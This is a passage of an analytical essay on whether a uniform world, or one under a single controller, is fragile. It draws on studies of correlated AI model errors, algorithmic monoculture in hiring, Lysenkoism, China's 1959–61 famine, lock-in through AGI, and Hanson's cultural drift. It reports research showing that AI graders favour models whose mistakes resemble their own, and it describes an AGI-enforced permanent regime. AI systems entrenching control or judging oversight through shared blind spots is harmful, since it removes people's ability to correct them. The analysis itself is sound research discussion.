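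In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a stricter measure, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82% by chance. If instead both are right on 85% and both are wrong on 5%, their results match on 90%. The 8-point increase over chance is divided by the 18 points between chance and perfect agreement, which gives a score of 0.44. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each option.

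They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. The scores rose with accuracy. Harder questions raised the scores only slightly, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models that had received extra training to follow instructions, and an unusual internal design did not seem enough to avoid it. The researchers had not established why it occurs. The models in both studies mostly date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may have changed since.

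Later work moved from examination questions to decisions. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) put seven models in 64 trading situations. They subtracted the part of each model's trades that a simple response to mispricing would explain, then compared what remained. Across the 21 pairs of models, more capable models behaved more alike. Averaging the decisions of more and more models could remove only about half the variance of a single model's behaviour, because correlation limits the reduction, as it does in a portfolio of shares.

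Having the same maker made no significant difference in this experiment. But the seven models came from four companies and included only about three pairs with the same maker, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The much larger study by Kim and colleagues found one. Buying from different companies therefore seems to reduce shared errors somewhat, though by less than the number of companies suggests.

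Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for one stock, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When traders run by an AI model replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The AI traders' similarity helped because they were right. In another version, every trader received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In a market made up entirely of AI traders, the average pricing error then reached five to seven times that of the random traders. With neutral comments, all of the AI traders' orders pushed the price in the right direction. With the false comments, only 68%, 54% or 42% did, depending on the model.

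This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the comments also included instructions to act on the lower value. Each simulated market contained only one AI model at a time, so the experiment does not show whether a mixture would have done better. It does illustrate a common cause outside the models, since different models given the same false news can make the same mistake even if their makers have nothing in common.

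A world with several rival AI systems may therefore still be a monoculture, even if no one controls them all. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term "monoculture collapse" for the joint failure of AI agents built on similar models. They discuss agents inside one organisation, but competing systems could fail together in the same way. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* adds that such a failure is hard to notice because it looks like agreement. If two AI reviewers overlook the same dangerous fault in a design, the operator sees only two approvals.

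These studies cover multiple-choice questions and simple trades, not the errors that could end a civilization. Even on these tasks, the models' mistakes differ a good deal. On the second leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave different answers 40% of the time. Five different AI systems would probably be safer against their own errors than five copies of one system, but much less safe than five whose errors were independent.

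### How a better algorithm can make worse decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that a shared algorithm can do harm without a shock like the blights, attacks and faulty files described so far, even if it is more accurate than whatever it replaces.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three candidates. One candidate is excellent and the other two are equally poor. Each firm has its own recruiter, who recognises the excellent candidate half the time and otherwise ranks the three at random. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. A software company then offers both firms an algorithm that recognises the excellent candidate 65% of the time and otherwise ranks at random. Both firms would receive the same ranking.

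| | Chance that either firm hires the excellent candidate | Each firm's own chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 92% | 46% |
| One uses the algorithm, one its recruiter | 94% | 52% with the algorithm, 42% with the recruiter |
| Both use the algorithm | 88% | 44% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does: 52% instead of 46% if the rival keeps its recruiter, and 44% instead of 42% if the rival has switched. So both switch, and both end up worse off, at 44% instead of 46%. If the first firm overlooks the excellent candidate, a second firm with its own recruiter judges the candidates independently, while a second firm with the same ranking takes the next name on the list.

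Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of human accuracy. Under fairly mild conditions, there is always a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt even though their two hires would be better on average without it. The result does not hold for every more accurate algorithm. In the example, an algorithm that recognised the excellent candidate more than 75% of the time would improve the joint result even if both firms used it. The harm is also modest, a fall from 92% to 88%, whereas a crop disease can destroy most of a harvest.

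Kim and colleagues tested such predictions with real résumés and job descriptions. They imagined up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a different language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but the gap shows how similar the models' rankings were.

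In a fuller simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, firms hired good applicants least reliably when they all used the same model, as the theory predicts. They did best with the latest model from each AI company. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy mattered more.

### One system made of many

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply to the critics of shared algorithms. Manish Raghavan had himself helped make the case against shared algorithms as an author of the earlier theorem. He and Hedden warn against condemning algorithmic monoculture on the strength of "a quick analogy with agriculture".

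Its main example is again hiring. Critics fear that if every firm uses the same algorithm, an applicant it rejects will find no work anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the number of jobs stays the same. Once one firm has hired the top candidate, the next must take the second, so just as many people find work as before. This reply is sound for jobs but not for survival, because the number of societies that can collapse is not fixed, and all of them could collapse at once. Hedden and Raghavan themselves say that the argument fails where nothing stops everyone from making the same choice, as when every film award could go to one actor.

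The paper's most important argument for a single controller is that if many different algorithms together contain more information than one, a central system can combine all their judgements in an ensemble and use them in every decision. In the paper's simulation, firms chose among 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of their ability. Firms that shared an ordinary algorithm did worst. Firms with independent estimates did better, though each used only its own. Firms that shared an algorithm averaging all those estimates for every hire did best.

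The advantage of averaging depends on independent errors, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge. Averaging removes less of the error when the estimates are correlated, but correlation also weakens the case for leaving the algorithms separate. Hedden and Raghavan's own doubt is practical, since a central system might have to ask a thousand hiring managers for their opinions to copy their variety, which would defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

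Bostrom allowed that a single controller could contain many agents with their own goals, which it could use as an internal ensemble. Suppose nine regions must each decide whether to adopt a new technology that is disastrous. Each has an adviser who would wrongly approve it 10% of the time, independently of the others. If every region follows its own adviser, 0.9 regions adopt the technology on average, and all nine do so once in a billion cases. If a controller follows the majority of the same nine advisers, it approves the technology in only about one case in 1,100, but all nine regions then adopt it. Majority voting therefore reduces the average loss from 0.9 regions to 0.008, but makes the loss of all nine almost a million times as likely.

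That comparison favors the divided world because it assumes that the advisers share no blind spots. Suppose instead that all nine are wrong together in 1% of cases, while each one's total error rate stays at 10%. The chance of total loss is then 1.00% for the separate regions and 1.06% for the controller, and the controller still loses only about a tenth as many regions on average. If independent societies would rely on similar AI advisers anyway, a controller with an honest internal ensemble gives up very little protection against total loss and avoids many local disasters.

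The rule for combining the advice matters as much as the advisers. If the controller adopted a technology only when all nine approved, independent advisers would let through a disastrous one once in a billion cases, as in the divided world. But if each adviser also wrongly rejected 10% of harmless technologies, this rule would block 61% of them. A controller impatient with so many refusals could return to majority voting, or to some weaker rule, and lose the protection even though the advisers were as varied as before.

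An ensemble also cannot supply information that all its members lack. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two sources of joint error in programs that learn from examples. Some errors come from random choices during training. Under suitable conditions, retraining on the same data produces programs that make different errors of this kind, so the chance that they all fail falls quickly as their number grows. Other errors come from gaps in the data, and retraining on the same data does not remove them.

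Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that needs different treatment. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of missing the group entirely, in which case ten programs trained on that sample would all have no data on it. If each program is trained on its own random sample of 1,000, the chance that all ten miss the group is about 0.005%. One program trained on all 10,000 people has the same chance of missing it, so a central system is no worse in this respect if it collects the same data. But a central system that always sampled from the same places could miss the same people every time, however many programs it trained.

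Separate groups may be better at finding such evidence. Hedden and Raghavan regard this as perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. If everyone shares all results and always chooses whatever looks best so far, a good option that does badly in its first few trials may never be tried again. Several groups that do not share results are less likely to make that mistake, and the paper proves that over a long enough period they identify the best option more often. A central system can avoid the problem by trying options that look worse, as online platforms do, but its controller must accept a poorer expected result now in order to learn more.

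An AI controller would have particular trouble choosing its own advisers, because if it relied on its own judgement it would tend to keep those that shared its blind spots. Goel and colleagues asked nine language models to grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One grader marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as right, compared with 67% for another company's model, although the other company's model was clearly more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

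It would also have difficulty recognising an adviser better than itself. In a similar test, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Whichever model supplied the key, the marking overrated less accurate models and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked correct answers as wrong wherever the key was wrong. Checking advice against later outcomes would correct some of these judgements, but too late if the first serious error is fatal.

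A good ensemble can also be given the wrong goal. In the hiring simulation, every estimate is of the same thing, a candidate's true ability, and averaging the estimates makes the result more accurate. If a controller used its advisers to maximise next year's harvest when the goal should have been to protect the soil, more accurate answers could ruin the soil sooner. CrowdStrike made a smaller mistake of this kind. Its separate program for checking files before release was also written to expect 21 input values, so it approved the faulty file.

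Hedden and Raghavan rely on competition to limit such errors. A firm that notices good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks can hire them and profit, so a bad algorithm should eventually lose its users. A single controller, by definition, has no competitors. An adviser might notice the error, but nobody could act on the warning without the controller's permission. After @stake dismissed Geer, his report still circulated and Microsoft's customers could still buy other computers.

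## Applying the comparison to institutions

Governments have often imposed one policy on a whole country and punished people who warned against it, so there is some evidence about what happens when nobody may act on a warning. In these cases, the shared gene corresponds to a rule that everyone must follow, the disease to a circumstance that the rule handles badly, and the outside reserve to a society that followed a different rule. If the comparison holds, places under the same rule should fail together, places under other rules should escape, and recovery should draw on what those other places kept.

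Writers tend to cite the same cases: Soviet biology under Trofim Lysenko, the Chinese famine of 1959–1961 and the end of the Ming dynasty's ocean voyages. This sample is biased because people remember the central policies that went wrong. Each of these states also had neighbours, and no government has ever ruled the whole world, so the cases are better evidence of how uniform policies fail than of how a world under one government would recover.

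### Lysenko's biology

The agronomist Lysenko made his name with vernalization, which meant chilling the seed of winter crops and sowing it in spring. He claimed this would greatly increase yields. Leading breeders thought the method promising but wanted thorough tests first. The government ordered farms to start using it in 1931 anyway. By 1935 it had proved far too laborious, and sometimes harmful because it reduced germination, as Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019) recount in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*. Stalin was looking for enemies at the time, and Lysenko blamed enemies for the failure.

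Lysenko's school also denied that genes exist and taught that plants pass on traits they acquire during their lives, which Stalin believed too. Soviet universities still taught genetics until August 1948, when the agricultural academy that Lysenko headed held a week-long meeting on biology. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In his closing statement, Lysenko disclosed that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his opening speech, and three of the eight immediately recanted.

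Ministries then closed genetics laboratories, withdrew textbooks and dismissed 127 teachers that autumn alone. Several thousand people eventually lost their posts or their rank. A resolution of the Academy of Sciences, translated in Michigan State University's *Party Control of Science-Genetics*, also ordered biologists to fight "toadyism and servility to foreign pseudo-science". The ban therefore also covered foreign genetics, the outside reserve, since a Soviet biologist who learned from it now risked his career.

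Earlier, between 1936 and 1938, the state had shot 12 of the agricultural academy's 52 full members. Nikolai Vavilov, who had travelled to about 50 countries and built a seed collection for plant breeders, starved to death in prison in 1943.

The amount of food lost to Lysenko's methods is harder to establish, because collectivisation, grain seizures and drought damaged harvests in the same years. The famine of 1932–1933, which killed about 6 million people, made the government more willing to believe his promises of quick results. He later promised Stalin 15,000 kilograms of wheat per hectare from a branching variety, when ordinary wheat yielded 700–800. Lysenko's influence seems to have been more a result of Soviet hunger than its cause, though his methods did nothing to relieve it.

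Soviet biology was also less uniform than it looked. Pavel Luk'yanenko bred a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat by genetic methods but told the 1948 meeting that he owed it to Lysenko's kind of biology. The physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's brother and president of the Academy of Sciences, endorsed Lysenko in public, but he wrote in his diary that it was all "so sad and shameful" and managed to limit the dismissals in his own institutes. Because people, unlike plants, can pretend to comply, Soviet plant breeding kept several methods under one name. The American maize crop of 1970 was instead more uniform than it looked, since seed sold under many names shared one cytoplasm.

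Recovery drew only partly on genetics preserved abroad. The discovery of the double helix in 1953 made Lysenko's ideas look absurd even to non-biologists. In 1955 more than 300 Soviet scientists, including the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter written by three biologists demanding an end to his dominance. The first new genetics laboratories opened in 1956–1957 inside physics institutes, which the party had left alone because it needed nuclear weapons. Geneticists who had survived the purge wrote the new textbook and gave the lectures.

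Foreign science supplied the knowledge and an embarrassing comparison, while people from inside the country rebuilt the field. Neither had much effect while the ruler objected. Stalin's death in 1953 made criticism possible, but Khrushchev soon gave Lysenko his support, and genetics returned fully to Soviet education only after the party removed Khrushchev in 1964. National borders preserved some variety even within the Soviet bloc, where countries abandoned the doctrine at different times. East German biologists hardly took it up, Hungarians were openly criticising it by 1953, and Romania kept it until the mid-1960s, according to Borinskaya and colleagues.

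### China's grain quotas

Lysenko's doctrine reached China too. He denied that plants of the same species compete with each other, and during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's 1958–1961 campaign to industrialise the country rapidly, officials had farmers plant seedlings much too close together. But bad farming explains only part of the famine that followed. Production per person fell only about 15% in 1959, and American maize yields fell by about as much in 1970 without causing a famine. In China, between 16.5 and 45 million people died, most of them in the countryside.

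Rural China as a whole had enough food to survive after the 1959 harvest. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that rural people still had an average of about 2,330 calories a day after the state had taken its share. They put the minimum for survival at about 800 calories, which seems low, but the average would exceed even twice that amount. An explanation of the famine therefore has to show why some districts had so much less food than others.

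The state collected grain by quota. At the start of each year planners estimated what each province would harvest, usually from figures at least two years old, and set the quota at roughly the amount by which the estimate exceeded local needs. Provinces divided their quotas among prefectures, and prefectures among counties. In the autumn officials collected the quota, whatever the harvest had been. The system took a larger share from productive regions, which was sensible in a normal year but put those regions at serious risk of shortage if the estimate was too high.

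Meng and colleagues illustrate this with two farming regions and a city. Each needs 100 tons of food. One year in five is bad, and both harvests fall by a fifth. The government fixes its quotas so that everyone consumes the same amount on average.

| Tons of food | Fertile region | Poorer region | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
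| Quota taken (−) or received (+) every year | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

If planners divided the bad year's 336 tons equally after the harvest, each place would get 112 tons and nobody would go short. Under the fixed quota, the fertile region starves, the poorer one has barely enough, and the city eats as usual.

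The real famine had this odd pattern. Across 19 provinces, death rates were higher where the land was more productive, which was not true in other years. Because official harvest figures from the Great Leap Forward were unreliable, Meng and colleagues estimated production from weather, soil, land area and population. They also counted survivors in 511 counties using the 1990 census, and found that counties with good growing conditions had unusually few people born around the time of the famine, even compared with others in the same province.

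They attribute 32–43% of the deaths to the quota system. Slow relief may account for part of that, but they cannot separate its effect from that of excessive collection. The deaths also depended on how unequally the system spread the shortfall. If every province had missed its estimate by the national average, about 15 kilograms of grain per person, their model would predict hardly any excess deaths.

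Other researchers put more weight on politics. Provincial leaders competed to look zealous, the state favoured the cities and kept exporting grain to pay for industrial equipment, and communal kitchens wasted food. Kung and Chen attribute about 16% of the deaths to political radicalism, which led some provinces to hand over more grain. Meng and colleagues found that the more radical provinces were, if anything, less productive, so radicalism is a poor explanation for why fertile regions suffered most, though it may still account for many of the remaining deaths. Both percentages are imprecise because the data come from so few provinces.

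Beijing fixed quotas in advance because local officials knew far more about their harvests than it did, and had reasons to understate them (to keep grain) or overstate them (to win promotion). A fixed quota gave them less to gain by lying, but it also meant that true reports of a bad harvest did not change the quota. By 1959 such reports were unwelcome anyway. That July the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the danger of famine with the leadership. Mao dismissed him, and the autumn collection went ahead.

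The government had also removed the usual ways of surviving a bad year by banning private grain stores and markets and stopping peasants from leaving for places with more food. Chinese peasants now depended on one distributor, as the Irish poor had depended on one crop, and they had no fallback if that distributor failed.

Systematic relief began only in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. In 1961 the government sent large amounts of grain to the villages, used up 30 million tons of reserves and became a net importer of grain. Some of the help therefore came from outside, as premise 4 implies. The government kept the quota system but cut its share of the harvest from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965. Later drops of 5–10% in production per person caused no famine, because the quota system was just as rigid but now left a wider margin for error.

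The famine supports the fragility argument better than Lysenko's biology does, but it didn't work quite like a blight. A fungus that kills one clone kills the rest in much the same way, whereas one grain rule did very different harm in different provinces. A disease also arrives from outside, but the government that had made the country vulnerable caused part of this shock itself, because the Great Leap Forward took labour and land away from farming.

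### Ming fleets and European courts

Between 1405 and 1433, the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions across the Indian Ocean. *The World in 1492*, from the University of Texas at Austin, describes his armada as the largest the world would see for five centuries. The first expedition had 317 ships and almost 28,000 men, according to a University of Delaware timeline. The court later ended the voyages. Columbus crossed the Atlantic in 1492 with three ships, after the king of Portugal had turned him down and the Spanish monarchs had hesitated for years. His brother also sought support from the English and French courts.

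Jared Diamond made this contrast famous in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). In his account, which *What if the eunuchs won?* summarises, a power struggle at court ended the voyages, and because China was united, one decision stopped fleets everywhere. The decision became irreversible because no shipyards were left to build ships that could prove it foolish. Macmillan's textbook *Ways of the World with Sources* similarly explains Europe's persistence partly by the lack of any authority that could have ordered its explorers home.

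The number of courts might matter because a promoter refused by one can try another. If each court has a 20% chance of backing an unusual project and decides independently, the chance that at least one of five agrees is 67%. The courts Columbus tried were not really independent, though. Scholars advising the Portuguese and Spanish crowns both objected that he had badly underestimated the distance to Asia. They were right, and he survived because an unknown continent was in the way.

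A competent single controller with good geographers would have turned Columbus down and been correct on the evidence, which makes it hard to present his voyage as a triumph of open-mindedness. Europe's division provided several chances to make a lucky mistake, much like Lévi-Strauss's gamblers at their separate tables. The peoples of the Americas suffered the consequences, and they might well have wished for an authority able to call the ships back.

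Everdell's *A Global Mission Refused?* reviews the literature on the end of the Ming voyages, and several objections weaken the contrast with Columbus. An article on the military history site Weapons and Warfare points out that Columbus's voyages were commercial speculations, while the treasure fleets were hugely expensive missions to impress foreign rulers. The officials who opposed the fleets thought the state had better uses for the money, which may have been good government. Gwydion Williams' *Why The Ming Sea Voyages Led To Nothing* adds that Zheng He found nothing new and nothing very profitable, while the Spanish came upon gold and societies they could conquer. Even if China had been divided among several courts, they might all have lost interest too.

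The emperor's policy was neither completely effective nor irreversible. Private merchants kept sailing to Southeast Asia to trade, often as smugglers, and in 1567 the court partly lifted its restrictions on private trade.

The dynasty ruled for two centuries after the last voyage, so this is at most a case of a missed opportunity, the kind of harm that worried Mill. It provides very little evidence about whether uniform societies collapse.

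### Smallpox and the advantages of acting together

Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, by common estimates, and people everywhere were susceptible unless they had survived it or been vaccinated. The Soviet Union proposed worldwide eradication in 1958, while Lysenko was still advising Khrushchev. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign in 1967, when the disease still infected an estimated 10–15 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

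Countries acting independently could not have achieved this. As long as the virus circulated in one country, every other country had to keep vaccinating, so the final benefit depended on the least successful health service. A common plan let rich countries pay for work in poor ones, which was cheaper than guarding their own borders forever. The world-ruling authority that Bostrom imagines would be good at solving this sort of problem.

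But the WHO did not control the campaign by itself. It could not compel anyone, and national health services did most of the work. One of the campaign's best methods was improvised locally. When vaccine ran short in eastern Nigeria in 1966, health workers stopped trying to vaccinate everybody, looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one. The method worked so well that the WHO spread it to other countries. The campaign might have failed if it had lacked either the local variation that produced this method or the central coordination that spread it.

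The WHO's earlier campaign against malaria was less successful. From 1955 it relied mainly on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. This helped to rid many countries of malaria, but mosquitoes evolved resistance, money ran short, and in 1969 the WHO gave up worldwide eradication as an immediate goal. Smallpox was an easier target because it had no animal host, its victims were easy to recognise and one vaccination gave long protection. A common method works better against a threat that stays the same than against one that adapts to it, as happened in the banana industry.

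Eradicating smallpox also created a new uniformity. Countries stopped routine vaccination, so most people now alive have no immunity and would be susceptible if the virus were released from a laboratory. Governments keep stocks of vaccine for that reason, much as plant breeders keep stocks of seed.

Some corrections work only if everyone makes them together. All of Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right at five o'clock one September morning in 1967. Even the Chinese government of 1961, which had caused a famine, could send grain to every province once it decided to. Historians cite its earlier public health measures, including widespread use of DDT, as one reason there was little epidemic disease during the famine. Such diseases had killed most of the victims of the Irish famine.

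However, a central authority's reach helps only if it corrects its errors quickly. Suppose ten countries each have a 30% chance of adopting some harmful policy, and any country that adopts it needs eight years to drop it. The expected harm is 24 country-years. If one authority decides for all ten, with the same chance of error and the same eight-year delay, the expected harm is still 24. It falls to 6 if the authority corrects itself in two years and rises to 90 if it takes thirty. The deadliest phase of the Chinese grain policy lasted about two years, while Lysenko's dominance lasted nearly thirty.

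A single authority tends to be slow to correct a bad policy for two reasons. It has no neighbour that avoided the policy and is visibly doing better, and its officials may be afraid to report failure. A ruler could deal with the second problem by protecting critics and running honest trials, or by consulting varied advisers, and some democracies do this fairly well. A neighbour to compare with is harder to replace. Regional trials help, but only with policies the ruler already thinks might be wrong.

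### Reform and replanting

People inside a failing institution can complain, experiment and vote, whereas a field of clones can't change its genes when it starts to die. The Soviet biologists who wrote the letter of 1955 and the Chinese officials who cut the grain quotas were responding to failure in this way. The crop comparison therefore exaggerates the danger of uniform institutions to the extent that they can reform, which varies by institution. The Soviet and Chinese governments both eventually changed course, but the Soviet government took a generation to do so, and the Chinese government let millions die before it acted.

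Rulers are harder to replace than crops because they resist. American growers replaced Texas cytoplasm corn within about two years, but many rulers are removed only by death, revolt or conquest. It is unclear whether any of these would still remove a single controller that uses advanced AI.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks they might not. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, he draws on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do more or less any intellectual work that people can. *AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature of society as locked in once its long-run possibilities have narrowed sharply, so that its future, which had been quite uncertain, is much less so.

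In this mechanism, the dominant power writes a constitution, which may be long and complicated, and trains an AGI that understands it and has the goal of enforcing it. It gives this system authority over the police and the army, or the robots that have replaced them. It stores copies of the system in several locations so that no single accident can destroy them all. It periodically starts up the original copy, which checks whether its successors still have the original goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

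The stored copies protect the constitution against fires and sabotage, but not against a mistake in the constitution, because every copy contains it. A second control room running the same faulty program has the same problem. The periodic check makes this worse because it is meant to undo any change in the system's goals, including improvements.

A dictator's death would no longer help either. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have copied his mind into a computer or trained an AGI to imitate him closely. Copies of him could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. They could have prevented the recovery of Soviet genetics, which began with Stalin's death and was complete only after his successor fell. An entrenched regime also need not rely on fear, because a government that could design the minds of new AI systems, and perhaps of children, could design them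 to approve of it.

Such a regime would not need all these powers at the start. If a world government can secure itself for ten years, it can use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and infers that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. He doesn't claim to be confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

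Lock-in is open to doubt. Nobody has built an AGI that reliably keeps one goal for decades, let alone for longer than any state has lasted. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Every past regime that meant to last forever has either fallen or changed a good deal. MacAskill replies that those regimes fell because of limits that technology may remove.

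Even a small chance of a near-permanent bad regime matters a great deal. A bad regime with a 2% chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average, while one with a 0.01% chance lasts 10,000 years. A 1% risk of the second regime means 100 expected years of bad rule, twice as many as the certainty of the first. Proponents of the fragility argument can therefore grant that a single controller would make fewer mistakes than ordinary governments and still object to it, because any mistake might last much longer.

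But this is no longer the argument about crops, in which disease makes a field collapse. MacAskill expects a locked-in regime to be unusually resistant to collapse, because its AI systems would foresee plagues, floods and rebellions, and in time there would be no new inventions to upset it. If he is right, premise 3 becomes less plausible for outside shocks, and the remaining risk is the controller's own error, including error about what is good. The bad outcome would be a society that cannot collapse and so never gets replaced. People may oppose a single controller because they fear it would be brittle or because they fear it would be permanent, but these are nearly opposite predictions.

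The two fears are compatible in one case, where a regime withstands every threat it foresaw and then meets one it did not. By then it might have governed for so long that no one remembered another way to live. Texas cytoplasm, by contrast, had been in the fields for less than two decades when race T arrived, and seed companies still had the fertile lines in stock.

Dividing power would not rule out lock-in. MacAskill notes that a country could entrench its constitution by the same method within its own borders, and that two rivals could bind themselves with a treaty that AGI systems enforce. If defence became much easier than attack, a balance between states could also become permanent. Such a world would keep its variety, and one bad constitution would ruin only one country. But each country would be stuck with its own mistakes, because it could no longer copy a neighbour that did better.

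A controller could instead plan for its own replacement. It might govern for a fixed term, require a fresh vote to renew every important law, or leave some territory under a government it could not overrule. Under the third arrangement, it would not quite be a single controller by Bostrom's definition. The first two depend on the controller keeping its word when the term runs out, and by then it would have had years to make refusal safe for itself.

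## Applying the comparison to values and cultures

Article 1 of UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity* (2001) calls cultural diversity "as necessary for humankind as biodiversity is for nature". Member states adopted the declaration unanimously, less than two months after the attacks of 11 September, partly to reject the idea that civilizations are bound to clash.

The wording came partly from a trade dispute. In the early 1990s France wanted to exempt films and other cultural goods from free-trade rules, which would have helped it protect its cinema against Hollywood. According to Sholomon-Kornblit's *The Value of Cultural Diversity*, when that campaign failed in the trade talks, the French took it to UNESCO, where they had many allies and the United States was not then a member, and "cultural exception" became "cultural diversity". UNESCO had used the second phrase since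 Lévi-Strauss, and had begun to describe poorer countries as rich in both languages and species. Sholomon-Kornblit objects that an economic interest came to look like an ethical value that nobody could dispute. This history makes the unanimous vote poor evidence that Article 1 is true, though it doesn't make the article false.

UNESCO values diversity as a source of "exchange, innovation and creativity", and Article 1 does not mention collapse. The comparison supports the fragility argument only if losing cultural variety could endanger people through some mechanism, and Robin Hanson's theory of cultural drift offers one.

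### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Hanson starts from a view common among researchers of cultural evolution, that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to copying one another. Groups with useful habits grow or attract imitators, and groups with harmful ones shrink. In *Our Big Oops* he compares this process to keeping a car on the road. A faster car on a more winding road needs a driver who sees further and steers better. Similarly, a culture needs more variety and stronger selection when it and its surroundings change quickly.

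Hanson argues that conditions were good three hundred years ago, when the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, largely independent and slow to change. War, famine and disease tested them often, and neighbours soon replaced any culture that had adopted ruinous customs. The world's population took about a thousand years to double, so old customs stayed useful for a long time.

Those conditions have disappeared. Nations absorbed the peasant cultures, leaving a few hundred national ones, and these have largely merged into a single world culture led by an elite whom everyone else copies. Cultures hardly ever die now, because people are richer, healthier and more peaceful. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change basic norms for reasons that have little to do with whether the resulting society will last. Core values therefore change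 faster than selection can remove the bad changes.

The theory covers only norms that a person can't easily change alone. Anyone can try a new way of running a shop, and badly run shops soon close, so Hanson thinks technology and business are evolving as well as ever. But if a couple want to marry at 19 and have six children in a city where nobody else does, the housing, the schools and their friends' expectations will all suit a different life.

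Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. Women worldwide had about five children each in the 1960s and now have a little over two, and in most rich countries they have too few to replace the population. In evolutionary terms, failing to reproduce is a clear failure. He also lists, more tentatively, mental illness, drug addiction and overspending on education and medicine. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to shrink and innovation to stop. Small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly orthodox Jews), would then dominate the world within a few centuries. He expects them to build a rich, peaceful monoculture of their own, which would drift too.

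This projection depends heavily on its assumptions. A group of one million people that doubles every twenty years, as Hanson says these groups do, would pass eight billion after 260 years. If it doubled every forty years, it would reach only about 90 million in that time. Such groups may also change as they grow, and some of their children may leave.

*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by an interviewer who largely agrees with Hanson, describes the forecast about innovation as probably the weakest part of his theory. The forecast relies on economic models in which the supply of new ideas depends on the number of people. Charles Jones, the economist whose paper Hanson cites, wrote that his results were "not a forecast". Boyd and Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution, think that universities and other specialised institutions have made invention depend less on population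 size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap AI with human-level abilities could keep innovation going, but doubts that it will arrive in time, a view the essay describes as quite pessimistic. AI would not stop values from drifting, and might make them drift faster.

Falling fertility is also weak evidence that uniformity is to blame. Contraception, longer schooling and lower child mortality all tend to reduce births, and they would probably have done so in a thousand separate cultures too. Variety would have helped only if some of them had responded differently. The Amish and the Haredim did, which is the best evidence for Hanson's view that separate cultures provide protection.

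A forum post, *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, asks from whose point of view the drift is a failure. If the Amish replace liberal societies, selection has worked. Hanson fears the loss of things his own culture values, such as its liberality and inventions. He replied in the comments that this was his point, since Romans who liked Roman culture had good reason to want to save it. He added that the fall of such a global culture would probably do widespread damage.

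That answer is reasonable, but it limits what the theory can show. An adaptive culture, in Hanson's sense, is one that lasts, and a culture can last while treating its members badly. The theory may help predict which values will survive, but it doesn't establish which ones should.

Hanson's monoculture also arose without a controller. National governments did some of the merging, often by suppressing local languages, but no authority above them ordered the rest. So stopping any one actor from ruling the world would not prevent this kind of uniformity. A controller might even be able to reverse it by protecting communities that wanted to live apart.

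Hanson does not predict total loss either. In his projection, civilization recovers because the dominant culture never absorbed the Amish and the Haredim, who act as an outside reserve. A controller that absorbed them would remove that protection.

Hanson's remedies are hard to accept. Splitting the world into many small, closed groups would restore variety but slow innovation. More poverty, war and disease would restore selection, at what he calls "obviously severe costs". In a later post he looks for ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation". The interviewer's essay describes his preferred solution as an extreme change in global governance, so his case against uniformity is not necessarily a case against central authority.

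### How cultures differ from species

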